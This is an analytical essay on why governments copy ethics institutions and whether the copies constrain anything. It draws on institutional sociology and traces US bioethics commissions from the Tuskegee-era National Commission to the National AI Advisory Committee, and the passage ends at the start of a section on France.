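# Why States Copy AI Ethics Institutions, and Whether the Copies Constrain Anything

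## How institutions are copied, and how to tell whether a copy works

A national ethics committee is a body with a national remit that advises on ethical questions in medicine, science or technology. The older ones deal mostly with medicine and biology, and people usually call them bioethics commissions. Since about 2017 many governments have also set up AI ethics councils, committees, centres and institutes, which advise on the harms of artificial intelligence or test for them. The bodies within each group closely resemble one another. A typical one has a well-known chair, a dozen or so experts from law, philosophy and the relevant science, and a small secretariat, and it publishes reports regularly.

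Governments may found AI ethics bodies because they worry about harm, or because having one makes a state look responsible. It would be useful to know which reason applies, and more useful to know whether the reason predicts what the body later changes.

In 1974 the US Congress created a commission on research with human subjects, after the press had exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Some governments that founded bioethics committees three decades later were responding to no such scandal, but to a declaration from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, recommending that states have ethics committees. A committee founded after a scandal won't necessarily constrain more than one founded on a recommendation, because a government can create a committee to make a scandal go away, and an international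 recommendation can give officials who already cared about bioethics the excuse they needed to act.

### Structure as a source of legitimacy

Well before most AI ethics bodies existed, sociologists were asking why organisations adopt structures that do little. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, pointed to field studies which kept finding that organisations did not run according to their charts. People broke the rules, decisions were not carried out, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. These findings were a puzzle for the standard account, descended from Max Weber, in which organisations have departments, job titles and written rules because these are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. If formal structure does not reliably coordinate work, its spread needs another explanation.

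Meyer and Rowan's explanation is legitimacy. They use "formal structure" to mean an organisation's list of offices, positions and programmes, together with the stated goals that connect them. Some parts of this structure come to be treated as rules in the wider society, so that everybody assumes a proper hospital or firm has them. Meyer and Rowan call these parts "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking their results, not that they are useless. An organisation that adopts them gains support and money and is more likely to survive, while one that leaves them out risks being accused of negligence. No Smoking signs protect a building's owner from that accusation whether or not anyone enforces them. Econometric forecasts reassure investors even though, as the article puts it, "no one may read, understand, or believe them", and managers can cite them after a failure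 to show that they had been prudent.

The same reasoning extends easily to ethics committees. When parliament asks about facial recognition, a minister who has a council can say that it is looking into the matter, instead of having to address the question directly.

Meyer and Rowan also explain where to expect this behaviour. They place organisations on a continuum. At one end, producers whose output customers can easily judge survive by being efficient. At the other, organisations such as schools and government bureaucracies, whose output is hard to judge, survive by conforming to what others expect of them. An ethics committee is close to this second end because nobody can count the harms it prevented. Meyer and Rowan argue that such organisations avoid being evaluated on results and use categories instead, so that hospitals, for example, count patients treated rather than patients cured.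 For an ethics body, the equivalent would be an annual report that lists meetings, opinions and consultations.

Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether such organisations are effective overall, and they allow that shared good faith might make them more effective in the long run, so the article is not the exposé it is often taken for. It is a work of theory that offers propositions and suggests ways to test them, and its examples are mostly American schools, hospitals and companies. Applying it to states requires the further assumption that they behave towards one another as school districts do, which needs evidence in each case.

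### Three pressures

Meyer and Rowan explain why an organisation would want an approved structure. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked how a whole field of organisations comes to share one. They used the term institutional isomorphism for the process by which organisations in the same field come to resemble one another, whether or not the shared form works better. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the force behind this process and that, as a result, people trying rationally to change their organisations make them more alike. They distinguished three sources of resemblance, any of which can affect a state founding an ethics body.

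Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on. Suppose a health ministry wants foreign sponsors to run clinical trials in its hospitals, but the sponsors will pay only for trials that an ethics committee has reviewed, so the ministry founds one. The committee will probably have the features the sponsors check and be poorly developed in other respects.

Mimetic pressure leads organizations to imitate others when they are uncertain what to do. For example, a government in 2018 might hear that machine learning will remake its economy but employ nobody who can say which harms will come first, so it announces something similar to what France or Britain has just announced. DiMaggio and Powell hypothesized that ambiguous goals and uncertain technology, among other things, make organizations more alike, and AI policy has plenty of both.

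Normative pressure comes from shared professional standards. Bioethicists train in similar programmes, read the same journals and sit on one another's panels. When a ministry asks them what to do about gene editing, they tend to recommend a committee, usually of the kind they have sat on, because that is what a competent member of their profession would advise. This pressure doesn't require anyone to threaten the ministry or to be confused about what to do.

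A single organisation can face all three at once. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, recounts an early case that DiMaggio and Powell observed first-hand, the New York public television station WNET. The Reagan administration had slashed the government funding on which the station relied, so the station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It also faced the kind of uncertainty that leads organisations to copy competitors, and its industry was becoming more professional, with staff moving between employers. Consultants then advised the station to replace its many small autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compare consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because the firms spread a few models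 across the country. International organisations do much the same among states when they hand out template statutes for ethics committees.

### Rival explanations

The three pressures explain why institutions resemble each other, but institutions can be similar without one government having influenced another. Political scientists reserve the term policy diffusion for cases where one government's choice affects another's, and they usually list four mechanisms: learning, competition, coercion and emulation. A government learns when it adopts a policy because it saw good results elsewhere. It competes when it adopts a policy to avoid losing investors, scientists or trial sponsors to a rival. The health ministry's situation above is an example of coercion. A government emulates when it adopts a policy because respected states have it, without evidence that it works. It is also possible that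 none of the four mechanisms was involved and each government responded to the same problem independently.

These explanations would leave different traces in the record of a founding.

| Explanation | Timing | Choice of model | Local adaptation | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent response | Soon after a harm or dispute at home, whatever the neighbours are doing | Whatever domestic law and habit offer | High from the start, since the remit fits the local dispute | In proportion to the local problem |
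| Learning from results | Years after the first bodies, once they have a record | The body with the best record, even if its country has little prestige | Keeps what worked and alters what would not travel | Enough to reproduce the parts that worked |
| Competition | Quickly after a rival moves | The design that investors or sponsors recognise | Shaped to the clients the state hopes to attract | Generous where those clients look |
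| Coercion | Just before a deadline, grant or accession decision | The one written into the demand | Only where the demand leaves room | Tied to outside money, and shrinks with it |
| Emulation | Soon after prestigious states or organisations endorse the form, before results exist | The most prestigious one | Little, with features that have no local use | Enough for a launch, thin afterwards |

These are tendencies, and some separate the explanations better than others. Learning is probably rare among ethics bodies because there are few results to learn from. A government that says it studied international best practice has often studied only which bodies exist and what their statutes say, which is compatible with pure emulation. A better sign of learning is that someone involved in the founding asked what the foreign body had changed.

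A committee with local features may still be a copy. *The Emulation of Western Organizational Patterns in Meiji Japan* describes how states that industrialised late took over the pioneers' organisational patterns and adapted them, to varying degrees, to their own societies. Influence also ran the other way, as when Britain emulated organisational systems that later modernisers had developed. The country that had the first committee may therefore have since borrowed from its imitators.

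Timing is the evidence of copying that misleads most often. A dozen countries can found similar bodies within three years because they are all responding to the same event, even if none of them is watching the others. In Weber's example, everybody in the street opens an umbrella when it starts to rain, and nobody is imitating anybody. Shared events can also explain ethics bodies. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and every country with fertility clinics then faced the same questions about embryos. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 reached nearly every government in the same few weeks. A similar structure is hardly better evidence than a similar date, since there are only so many ways to organise advice to a government, and a panel of experts with a secretary is the obvious one.

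Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared good choices. A founding decree is strong evidence if it repeats phrases from a foreign statute or creates a seat for a kind of institution that the country does not have. Records of study visits and foreign drafters also count as evidence. So does a body whose subject barely exists at home, such as a council on AI safety in a state with no AI developers and hardly any AI in public use, although such a state may reasonably be thinking ahead.

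The comparison should also include countries that founded no ethics body, because a study that looks only at states with one will find pressure to have one in every case. Beckert (2010) complains that even theories built to explain divergence, which speak of "translation" and "hybridization", start from pressure towards similarity and then describe how it is diluted on arrival. He argues that understanding convergence requires asking by what mechanisms a model that prevails in one place emerges, or fails to emerge, in another.

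### Two ways for a structure to come apart from its purpose

A copied institution may still work. Meyer and Rowan called one way it can fail "decoupling". An organisation that needs an approved structure and also has practical work to do can keep the two separate. The structure stays on paper for outsiders to see, and the staff do whatever the situation demands.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that focusing on the familiar gap between policy and practice obscures a second gap, which is now more common and matters more. Demands for accountability and transparency have made it harder for organisations to adopt a policy and ignore it, so they carry out policies that have no clear connection to the intended goal. They call this a gap between means and ends.

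An ethics council that was created by decree but never met is a case of policy without practice, and a journalist could expose it quickly. A council has means without ends if it meets every month, consults widely and publishes careful opinions while hospitals and ministries carry on as before. This is much harder to expose because everyone involved is working hard. Bromley and Powell expect three consequences from efforts to monitor activities of this kind: internal structures grow more complex, the organisation is constantly reformed, and resources drift away from its core goals. A state would fit this description if it answered doubts about its AI council by adding a working group, then a new strategy, then an observatory to monitor the strategy.

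Organizations can also follow a practice without having a formal policy for it. In *Decoupling in a Different Way*, Desai (2026) studied community policing in a nationwide panel of law enforcement agencies and found no support for the idea that powerful outsiders could push agencies to adopt the formal policies more aggressively as the underlying practices became more common. American policing is very different from national ethics advice, but practice can exist without formal policy in AI too. A country with no AI council may restrain AI through its courts or its data protection authority, so the number of councils is a poor measure of restraint.

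### Isomorphic mimicry

Development economists found the same thing in poorer states and gave it a less neutral name, isomorphic mimicry. In *Looking Like a State* (2012), Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews define it as adopting the outward forms of organisations that work elsewhere to hide that one's own do not. They distinguish what an institution looks like (its form) from what it does (its function), and they regard confusing the two as one of the most damaging mistakes in sixty years of development policy.

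Three of their cases show how varied the problem is. Mozambique reformed its budget system until only South Africa and Mauritius scored higher in Africa on the donors' assessment framework. Its indicators for rules on paper averaged a B and those for implementation a C, which is roughly a gap between policy and practice. Officials in the ministries also said that nobody had asked them what sort of system they needed. India did carry out its 2001 national schooling programme, with bigger budgets, better buildings and higher enrolment. But surveyors had found 48 percent of teachers absent in rural areas of the states they visited in 1996, and their preliminary figure when they returned in 2008 was the same. In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission paid for a state-of-the-art courthouse that the courts used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

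This adds to the older sociology by explaining why the arrangement lasts. An organisation can earn legitimacy by showing results or by pointing to a model that experts have declared to be best practice. Where donors pay for the model, staff learn that following the template is safer than solving a local problem in an unfamiliar way. Donors mostly don't intend this. Pritchett and colleagues call the outcome a capability trap, and say it is deepened by a second mechanism, premature load bearing. Outsiders see an organisation that looks like its counterpart in a rich country and give it the same tasks far too early, and it fails under them. This could well happen to a national ethics committee of part-time volunteers, with one secretary, that is suddenly expected to oversee every AI system in the public sector.

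Pritchett and colleagues chose their cases because they knew them well, so the cases show that mimicry happens but not how often. They also accept that some things, such as vaccines, transplant well. Work that depends on many discretionary encounters between people, such as teaching or judging, is harder to transplant. Ethics advice to a government seems to fall between the two. A small state can find the few capable people and the time needed to write an opinion on embryo research. Getting every hospital in the country to follow that opinion is more like getting teachers to turn up, because it depends on what many people choose to do.

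Descriptions of the argument also differ on intent. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, in a book chapter also called *Looking like a state*, describe a tendency of governments to replicate the successes of others until "looks like" substitutes for "does", which could happen even when the people involved are completely sincere. A summary of their argument published by the Center for Global Development describes governments that "pretend to reform", which is a different accusation and needs different evidence.

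Ethics washing, a more hostile accusation than decoupling, means using ethical language or committees to look responsible while avoiding binding limits. Decoupling describes a gap and leaves open how it arose. An accusation of ethics washing adds a motive and a claim that the committee helped somebody avoid a binding limit. It is therefore strongest when the critic can name that limit, such as a bill that ministers shelved when they announced the council, or a promised regulator that they replaced with an advisory panel. If no binding rule was ever in prospect, a weak council may be disappointing, but it is not ethics washing.

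### When an empty promise acquires force

An ethics body may still constrain a state even if its founders wanted it for show, because once the state has said publicly that it takes ethical advice, other people can quote the statement back. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 mainly to have its post-war borders recognised, and the passages on human rights seemed a small concession. The next year, a group of dissidents in Moscow began to document breaches of those passages and send the reports abroad, where Western governments used them at the follow-up conferences. This attention did not protect the group, however. The authorities arrested most of its members, and the last ones still free dissolved it in 1982.

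Insiders matter at least as much as critics. Meyer and Rowan observe that people who take part in a ceremonial structure commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. Somebody who agrees to chair a decorative council has a reputation to protect and may not want a purely decorative role. Such a chair can ask for documents, publish a dissent or resign publicly, and each of these takes away some of the credit the government founded the council to get. If Bromley and Powell are right that audiences now check whether policies are carried out, a committee that exists only on paper should be unstable and either disappear or start to do something.

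Pritchett and colleagues would expect the opposite, since they argue that the copy survives by satisfying people who never ask about results. I don't expect the disagreement to be settled in general. Which side is right probably depends on whether anyone has both a reason to hold the government to its commitments and a safe way to do it. A free press helps, and so do fixed terms that stop a minister from dismissing awkward members. A duty to respond, which legally requires a government to accept a body's advice or publish its reasons for refusing, also helps, because without one the government can ignore the advice with little consequence.

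### A ladder of constraint

To compare bodies one needs a measure of what they do that does not reward mere activity. Constraint, in what follows, means a decision by a government, firm or researcher that changed, stalled or failed because of the body. Evidence for it comes in grades, which form a ladder:

1. The body publishes advice.
2. Someone with power cites the advice, in a law, a judgment, a budget or a debate.
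3. A decision comes out differently because of the advice.
4. A decision comes out differently although the body's own sponsor wanted it otherwise.

An ethics body can publish opinions and be cited without constraining anyone. A minister may cite an opinion because it supports what the ministry had already decided. Showing that the body changed a decision requires some evidence of what would have happened without it, such as an earlier draft of the bill, the original version of a research application, or a planned launch date that slipped. The top rung, a decision that went against what the sponsor wanted, is the most convincing because that decision probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

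The ladder misses constraint that leaves no record. A researcher who expects a refusal may never apply, and a chair may talk a minister out of a bad idea over lunch. A low position therefore means only that evidence of constraint is lacking. The ladder also measures a committee's power, not how wisely it is used, so a committee that blocks a useful vaccine trial against its government's wishes is placed on the top rung.

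### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each body: what triggered it, what model it followed, what powers it got, and which decisions it changed. The first two cover most of a body's origin, meaning why and how it came into being, whether from a domestic harm or dispute, a wish for standing, outside pressure, or a mixture. A body's powers come between its origin and any constraint it imposes, and they may explain that constraint better than its origin does. A body that issues licences changes decisions every week, whatever its founders intended, while an advisory council has to persuade someone to change each decision.

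States probably tend to have mixed motives for copying an institution. A government that has just had a research scandal needs to prevent another and restore public trust in its hospitals, and one committee can serve both needs. Officials may also sincerely support the same institution for different reasons. A civil servant who has worried about biased algorithms for years may win the finance ministry's support for a council by arguing that it would improve the country's image.

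Founding speeches reveal little about a government's motives, because a government that only wants to appear concerned will say the same things as one that is. Conduct is better evidence, but it also needs careful interpretation. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Similarly, a council that achieves nothing may have had cynical founders, or sincere ones who never secured a budget.

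Evidence about why a body was founded has to come from the founding itself: whether ministers gave it money and staff, whom they appointed, whether they let it choose its own subjects, and whether they asked for its advice before or after they had made up their minds. What the body did in later years is evidence of whether it constrained anyone. If a failure to constrain also counted as proof that the founders only wanted standing, origin would predict constraint by definition.

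## United States: bioethics commissions founded after a scandal

The US federal government has founded bioethics bodies in very different circumstances. *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017) counts nine since 1974. The first helped write rules that still govern medical research on people, and another closed without issuing a report. All nine worked under the same constitution and drew members from much the same professions, so the differences between them are easier to interpret than differences between countries.

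### From Mondale's hearings to Tuskegee

In 1968 the Senate debated a proposal for a National Commission on Health Science and Society, which would have examined the social and moral side of medical advances. Its sponsor, Walter Mondale of Minnesota, held hearings at a time when scientists were discussing fertilisation outside the body and the press carried rumours of human cloning. Two years earlier, the anaesthetist Henry Beecher had published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on unethical experiments. The heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg opposed a commission, telling Congress that moralists would use it to obstruct medicine. But James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, thought that the public should have a say. The House of Representatives never took up Mondale's proposal.

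In July 1972 newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study, which the US Public Health Service had been running in Alabama for forty years. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), a history written for Congress by its technology advisers, the researchers observed about 600 Black men, more than 400 of whom had syphilis, and recruited them with promises of free treatment, food and burial. They performed spinal taps without anaesthetic and withheld penicillin long after it had become the preferred drug in 1945. They also told draft boards not to call the men up, because army doctors would have treated them. Officials later explained to Congress that penicillin would have stopped the disease and made its long-term effects impossible to follow.

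The health department appointed its own panel to examine the study, but Congress wanted more. Capron (2017) infers in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* that legislators did not trust the department to handle the problem internally, and wanted someone to examine research ethics as a whole, in public, and report to Congress as well as the department. Senator Edward Kennedy championed the idea, and this time the House supported it too.

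The scandal also changed the commission's purpose. Mondale had wanted a body to think about new technologies, but Congress created one that dealt mainly with protecting research subjects. His original question became a "special study", which the commission largely handed to a contractor. Brian and Cook-Deegan describe the result as 568 barely coherent pages that few people know exist.

### What the 1974 Act required

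Congress passed the *National Research Act* (1974) that July. (The Act is dated 12 July, four weeks before Richard Nixon resigned, although Brian and Cook-Deegan say Gerald Ford signed it.) The Act created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Exactly five of its eleven members had to have experience of research on human subjects.

Section 205 required the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare to respond to each recommendation. Within 60 days of receiving one, the Secretary had to publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and invite comments. Within 180 days of publication, the Secretary had to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate. If it was, the department had to act as quickly as feasible; otherwise, the Secretary had to publish the refusal with adequate reasons. The Act set no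 penalty for failing to meet these requirements.

The commission published its first report, on research involving fetuses, in May 1975, and by July the department had turned the recommendations into regulations. The Office of Technology Assessment credits this speed to the duty to respond. The department may also have hurried because Congress had banned federal support for most research on living fetuses only until the commission made its recommendations. The report therefore ended the ban, and the department needed rules to replace it.

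The best-known of the later reports is the *Belmont Report* of 1978, which sets out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons requires informed consent, and beneficence requires weighing a study's risks against its benefits. Justice requires choosing subjects fairly, which rules out picking people, as at Tuskegee, because they are poor and easy to reach. The department built its regulations around these principles. A scientist who wants federal money for a study on people has to submit the plan to an institutional review board, a committee usually based at the scientist's own university or hospital. The board checks the consent procedure and the risks, and can demand changes or reject the plan. The Food and Drug Administration adopted the same approach for trials of the products it regulates.

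This is constraint in the full sense, and it still happens every working day, although the commission closed in 1978. The commission is only partly responsible for it. Section 212 of the same Act already required every institution applying for research money to have a review board, and the Public Health Service had asked its grantees for something similar since 1966, while its own study in Alabama went on. The commission's contribution was mostly to set out what the boards should look for and which subjects, such as children and prisoners, needed extra protection.

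Several of its other reports had little effect. The department largely ignored the one on psychosurgery (brain surgery to change behaviour). The department also proposed regulations on research with people in mental institutions but never completed them, which the Office of Technology Assessment calls a violation of the law. The duty to respond seems to have worked only while the commission was there to insist on it. Capron explains that only Congress could punish an agency for failing to respond, and once a commission has closed, nobody is left to complain to Congress.

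### The successors

Most of the dates and founders below come from Capron's table of federal commissions. The table omits the Ethics Advisory Board and the embryo panel, which Brian and Cook-Deegan count because both bodies did similar work.

| Body and years active | Founder and occasion | Power | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission, 1974–78 | Congress, after Tuskegee | Duty to respond | Federal rules for research on people |
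| Ethics Advisory Board, 1978–80 | Health department, on the National Commission's advice | Review required before IVF funding | Approved IVF research in principle, but no funding followed |
| President's Commission, 1980–83 | Congress, wanting a broader successor | Duty to respond | State laws on death, oversight of gene therapy |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, 1988–89 | Congress, to replace the President's Commission | Advice | No reports |
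| Human Embryo Research Panel, 1994 | National Institutes of Health, to prepare for funding | Advice | Clinton rejected its most disputed proposal and took many others |
| Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, 1994–95 | Clinton, after reports of Cold War experiments | Advice | Found the government at fault |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission, 1996–2001 | Clinton, for research subjects and genetic information | Advice | Reports on cloning and stem cells |
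| President's Council on Bioethics, 2001–09 | George W. Bush, during the stem cell dispute | Advice | Public debate |
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, 2010–16 | Obama, replacing Bush's council | Advice | Inquiry into US experiments in Guatemala |

Congress created the President's Commission in 1978 and extended the duty to respond to recommendations from one department to every federal agency. The commission hardly used this power. Its policy was to write consensus reports and make few specific recommendations. In *Defining Death* (1981) it proposed a model law under which a person is dead once either the heart and lungs or the entire brain has irreversibly stopped working, and states across the country enacted it or a similar law. Kansas had recognised brain death in law as early as 1970, and Capron himself treats the topic as one where years of debate had already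 produced agreement. The commission probably made state laws more uniform and sped up their passage, but it did not have to overcome much resistance.

Its 1983 report on ending life-sustaining treatment is a harder case, because the subject was controversial. Some commissioners initially believed that doctors must never withdraw such treatment, but changed their minds as they reasoned from the principle that patients may refuse care that offers them nothing they value. Capron, the commission's executive director, says that none of its other reports influenced courts as much. The Office of Technology Assessment agrees, but it relies partly on Capron and on Albert Jonsen, a former commissioner.

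*Splicing Life* (1982) began as an attempt to relieve pressure on the White House after the leaders of three national religious organisations, Protestant, Catholic and Jewish, warned President Carter in 1980 about the dangers of genetic engineering. His science adviser passed the question to the commission. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the report led the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a working group on human gene therapy. That is more plausible than Brian and Cook-Deegan's claim that the report was the basis for the committee itself, which had existed since 1976. Capron also credits the report with protecting the field from "draconian" laws. A critic could call that ethics washing, since the commission helped scientists avoid binding limits, but the advisory committee reviewed individual research protocols, so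 researchers did face more scrutiny than before.

### A missing board that blocked research

The Ethics Advisory Board had a power that the others lacked. Under federal regulations, the health department could not fund any research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) until the board had reviewed it.

Brian and Cook-Deegan date the board from 1974 to 1979, while the Office of Technology Assessment and the encyclopedia article *Bioethics Committees and Commissions* date it from 1978 to 1980. The later dates are almost certainly right, because the department created the board on the advice of the National Commission, which began only in 1974, and the Office of Technology Assessment reprints the board's charters.

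In May 1979 the board concluded that some IVF research was ethically acceptable and set out conditions for funding it. According to Capron, no Secretary ever acted on this conclusion. In 1980 the department disbanded the board at the direction of the White House science office. Policymakers had confused the board's job of reviewing particular kinds of research with the broader role of the new President's Commission, and Congress had persuaded the department to divert the board's money to the commission. The regulation requiring the board's approval for IVF research remained in force, even though the board no longer had any members.

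The claim that the board's lapse blocked federal funding for years is therefore correct, but the lapse cannot be the whole explanation, since no money had followed the board's approval in 1979 either. NIH estimated that scientists did not submit more than 100 applications between 1980 and 1987 because they knew that nobody could review them. It is unusual for anyone to try to count the applications that a rule deterred, and the number can only be rough. In 1988 the department promised to revive the board and published a draft charter, which most commenters supported. Nobody signed the final version before the Reagan administration ended, and the first Bush administration did not revive the board either. Congress removed the requirement in 1993. *Bioethics Committees and Commissions* traces the moratorium to a pronouncement by the board, which makes it sound as if the board had opposed the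 research.

### Abortion and the later panels

Congress tried again in 1985 with a body of its own, the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee. Twelve members of Congress, divided equally between the parties and chambers, were to appoint and oversee fourteen experts. Congressional leaders took nearly a year to choose the twelve members, who took another two and a half years to choose the experts. The committee first met in September 1988, less than a week before its authority was due to expire. It continued past that deadline and met once more, in February 1989. Then the senators on the overseeing board split over abortion and could not agree on a chairman. Congress cut the budget and made spending conditional on filling the post, and the committee expired that September.

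NIH had meanwhile needed advice on transplanting fetal tissue into patients with Parkinson's disease. With no Ethics Advisory Board to ask, it convened a temporary panel of 21 people, who voted 17 to 4 in December 1988 that federal funding was acceptable with safeguards. The Secretary extended the existing moratorium anyway. It lasted until a new president, Bill Clinton, lifted it in January 1993 and told NIH to base its guidelines on the same panel's report.

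In 1994, the Human Embryo Research Panel recommended, among other things, that scientists be allowed to create embryos for research under certain conditions. President Clinton rejected this recommendation within hours of the report's release but adopted many of the others. Those had little time to take effect, because in 1996 Congress barred federal money for any research that creates or destroys embryos.

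The government had no duty to respond to the three presidential councils that followed. After the birth of Dolly the sheep, Clinton's commission proposed a federal law against cloning children, but Congress did not pass one. George W. Bush announced his council in the same speech as his stem cell policy, so he had already decided the question that prompted its creation. Its first chairman, Leon Kass, preferred setting out competing moral positions to seeking agreement. Obama's commission, which closed in 2016, put public education first. It also investigated experiments from the 1940s in which American researchers had deliberately exposed Guatemalans to sexually transmitted diseases.

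### Whether concern at the founding produces effect

Tuskegee is good evidence that concern leads to constraint. Mondale had held hearings on much the same kind of commission before the scandal, but Congress did not create one. The commission it founded after the scandal changed research throughout the country.

The claim is less good at explaining differences between reports. The National Commission's work on fetuses led to regulation in about two months, while its work on psychosurgery led to none, although the same Act covered both subjects. *A Broader Bioethics* (Schwartz 2017) names only two reports by American commissions that indisputably transformed public policy, *Belmont* and *Defining Death*. *Belmont* came from the National Commission, which was founded after a scandal, but *Defining Death* came from the President's Commission, which had no scandal of its own and was founded because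 Congress wanted a broader successor.

A duty to respond does not fully explain why governments adopted recommendations either. Federal agencies had to respond only to those two commissions, and the states, which had no such duty, adopted the definition of death. New York's Task Force on Life and the Law could not require a response either. The state founded it in 1984, after a grand jury found widespread abuse of orders not to resuscitate patients, and by 1993 all of its recommendations had become law or regulation in some form. This was partly because its members looked for proposals the legislature would accept and avoided abortion. The record is therefore stronger evidence that the members had good political judgement than that the task force constrained the state.

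The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that successful commissions had enough staff and money, flexible agendas, open proceedings, diverse members and relatively little political interference. These conclusions are sensible, but the Office had only one clear federal failure to learn from. The failed committee's lack of staff was partly a result of its failure, because Congress cut its budget after a quarrel over its chairman.

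The subject of the advice seems to explain more. Most of the clearest rejections and breakdowns, from the Ethics Advisory Board to the embryo panel, concerned fetuses or embryos. The 1975 report on fetal research is an exception, but it came before the two parties had taken opposing sides on abortion. When half of Congress objects to the question, a founder's sincere concern does little to help the commission.

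Tuskegee probably mattered most through the law Congress was willing to pass while the public was still angry. The law included a duty to respond to the commission's advice, review boards and a temporary ban on research, and it placed the commission inside the department that would have to apply that advice. After the anger faded, the department began to ignore its duty to respond, but the review boards survived because they had become a condition of funding.

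Brian and Cook-Deegan object to judging commissions only by whether policy changed. A commission can also give politicians time to think while tempers cool, clarify disagreements, educate the public, or help a politician act without following its advice. They argue that the embryo panel helped Clinton in this last way, because he could place himself to the right of its most controversial proposal and adopt much of the rest.

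They are right that a commission can be worth having even if it constrains nobody. Bush's council, for example, may have improved the public debate. But some of the uses they list, such as delaying a decision or deflecting criticism from a president, are what we would expect of a body that exists to make its sponsor look responsible. If delay and action both count as success, almost no commission can fail. Their argument is a good reason not to call a quiet commission worthless, but it doesn't settle whether the commission changed anyone's decision.

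### The National AI Advisory Committee

The closest American counterpart in AI, the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), did not begin with a scandal. Congress created it in section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which was part of a large defence bill. Donald Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, although FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) credits him with signing it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the committee. NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* lists the subjects that the law assigns to the committee, with American competitiveness first and accountability and legal rights near the end. A separate subcommittee deals with AI in law enforcement. The motives for creating the committee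 were therefore mixed, but owed more to a wish to lead in AI than to alarm about any particular harm.

The committee is advisory. The law requires it to report to the President and Congress, at first within a year and then at least every three years, but does not require anyone to reply. The government was slow to start. The Commerce Department appointed 27 members in 2022. They first met that May, and in July FedScoop described the first report as overdue.

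After two years the members published a summary of their achievements, *NAIAC Impact May 2024* (2024). They had heard more than 70 experts in 26 public sessions and produced 18 sets of recommendations, 6 findings, 2 statements and 2 annual reports. Meyer and Rowan would have expected such a list. But the summary also claims that President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 put many of the recommendations into practice. Its examples include a chief AI officer in each agency, a White House council to coordinate AI policy, easier immigration for AI experts, the use of NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and a national programme to give researchers computing power.

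Some of these would probably have happened anyway. The 2020 law that created the committee also required NIST to write the risk framework and set up a task force to plan the research programme. The committee more plausibly influenced the creation of the chief AI officers, because it recommended a similar post in its first annual report, some months before the order. It may have reached the third rung of the ladder, but without an earlier draft of the order or testimony from the people who wrote it, the evidence only supports placing it on the second.

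Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, although his administration kept the chief AI officers. Eight days later the committee approved ten recommendations to him, and its chair, Miriam Vogel, praised his early attention to AI. The members proposed a national campaign for AI literacy, help for workers who might lose their jobs, more staff for the National AI Initiative Office, and more money for the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST. They presented all ten as ways to advance American leadership, the new administration's stated aim. An advisory committee with no power over its sponsor has good reason to frame its advice in the sponsor's terms.

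Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had dismissed every member of its advisory boards, including its AI Safety and Security Board. By August 2026 the administration had closed more than 100 science-focused federal committees, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). NAIAC still exists, probably because only Congress can repeal the law that requires it, but it shows few signs of activity. In July 2026 its NIST page listed no upcoming meetings, and the list of members was available only by email. The committee was open to nominations, and according to the page, members might advise on subjects in Trump's AI Action Plan. In January a House subcommittee had held a hearing to prepare for renewing the 2020 Act, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing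 America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

That autumn, the White House put officials in charge of its new AI body, the "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the force set up protocols, committees and a study of risks, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

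The law also still required the Ethics Advisory Board after it had stopped meeting. The department could not fund IVF studies without the board's review, so the board's absence held up research for more than a decade. No federal decision about AI has to wait for NAIAC, so a government can leave the committee idle without consequences for itself.

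## France: a permanent bioethics committee and its digital offshoot

All nine federal bioethics bodies in the United States have closed, most of them within five years. France's National Consultative Ethics Committee (CCNE) has met since 1983. Its advice is not binding, but it has an established role in making French bioethics law. Since 2019 the French state has tried to build a similar committee for digital technology, in the same building and with some of the same people. Because the two committees have so much in common, France is an unusually good place to see whether a committee's form keeps its influence when it is copied.

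### A founding without a scandal

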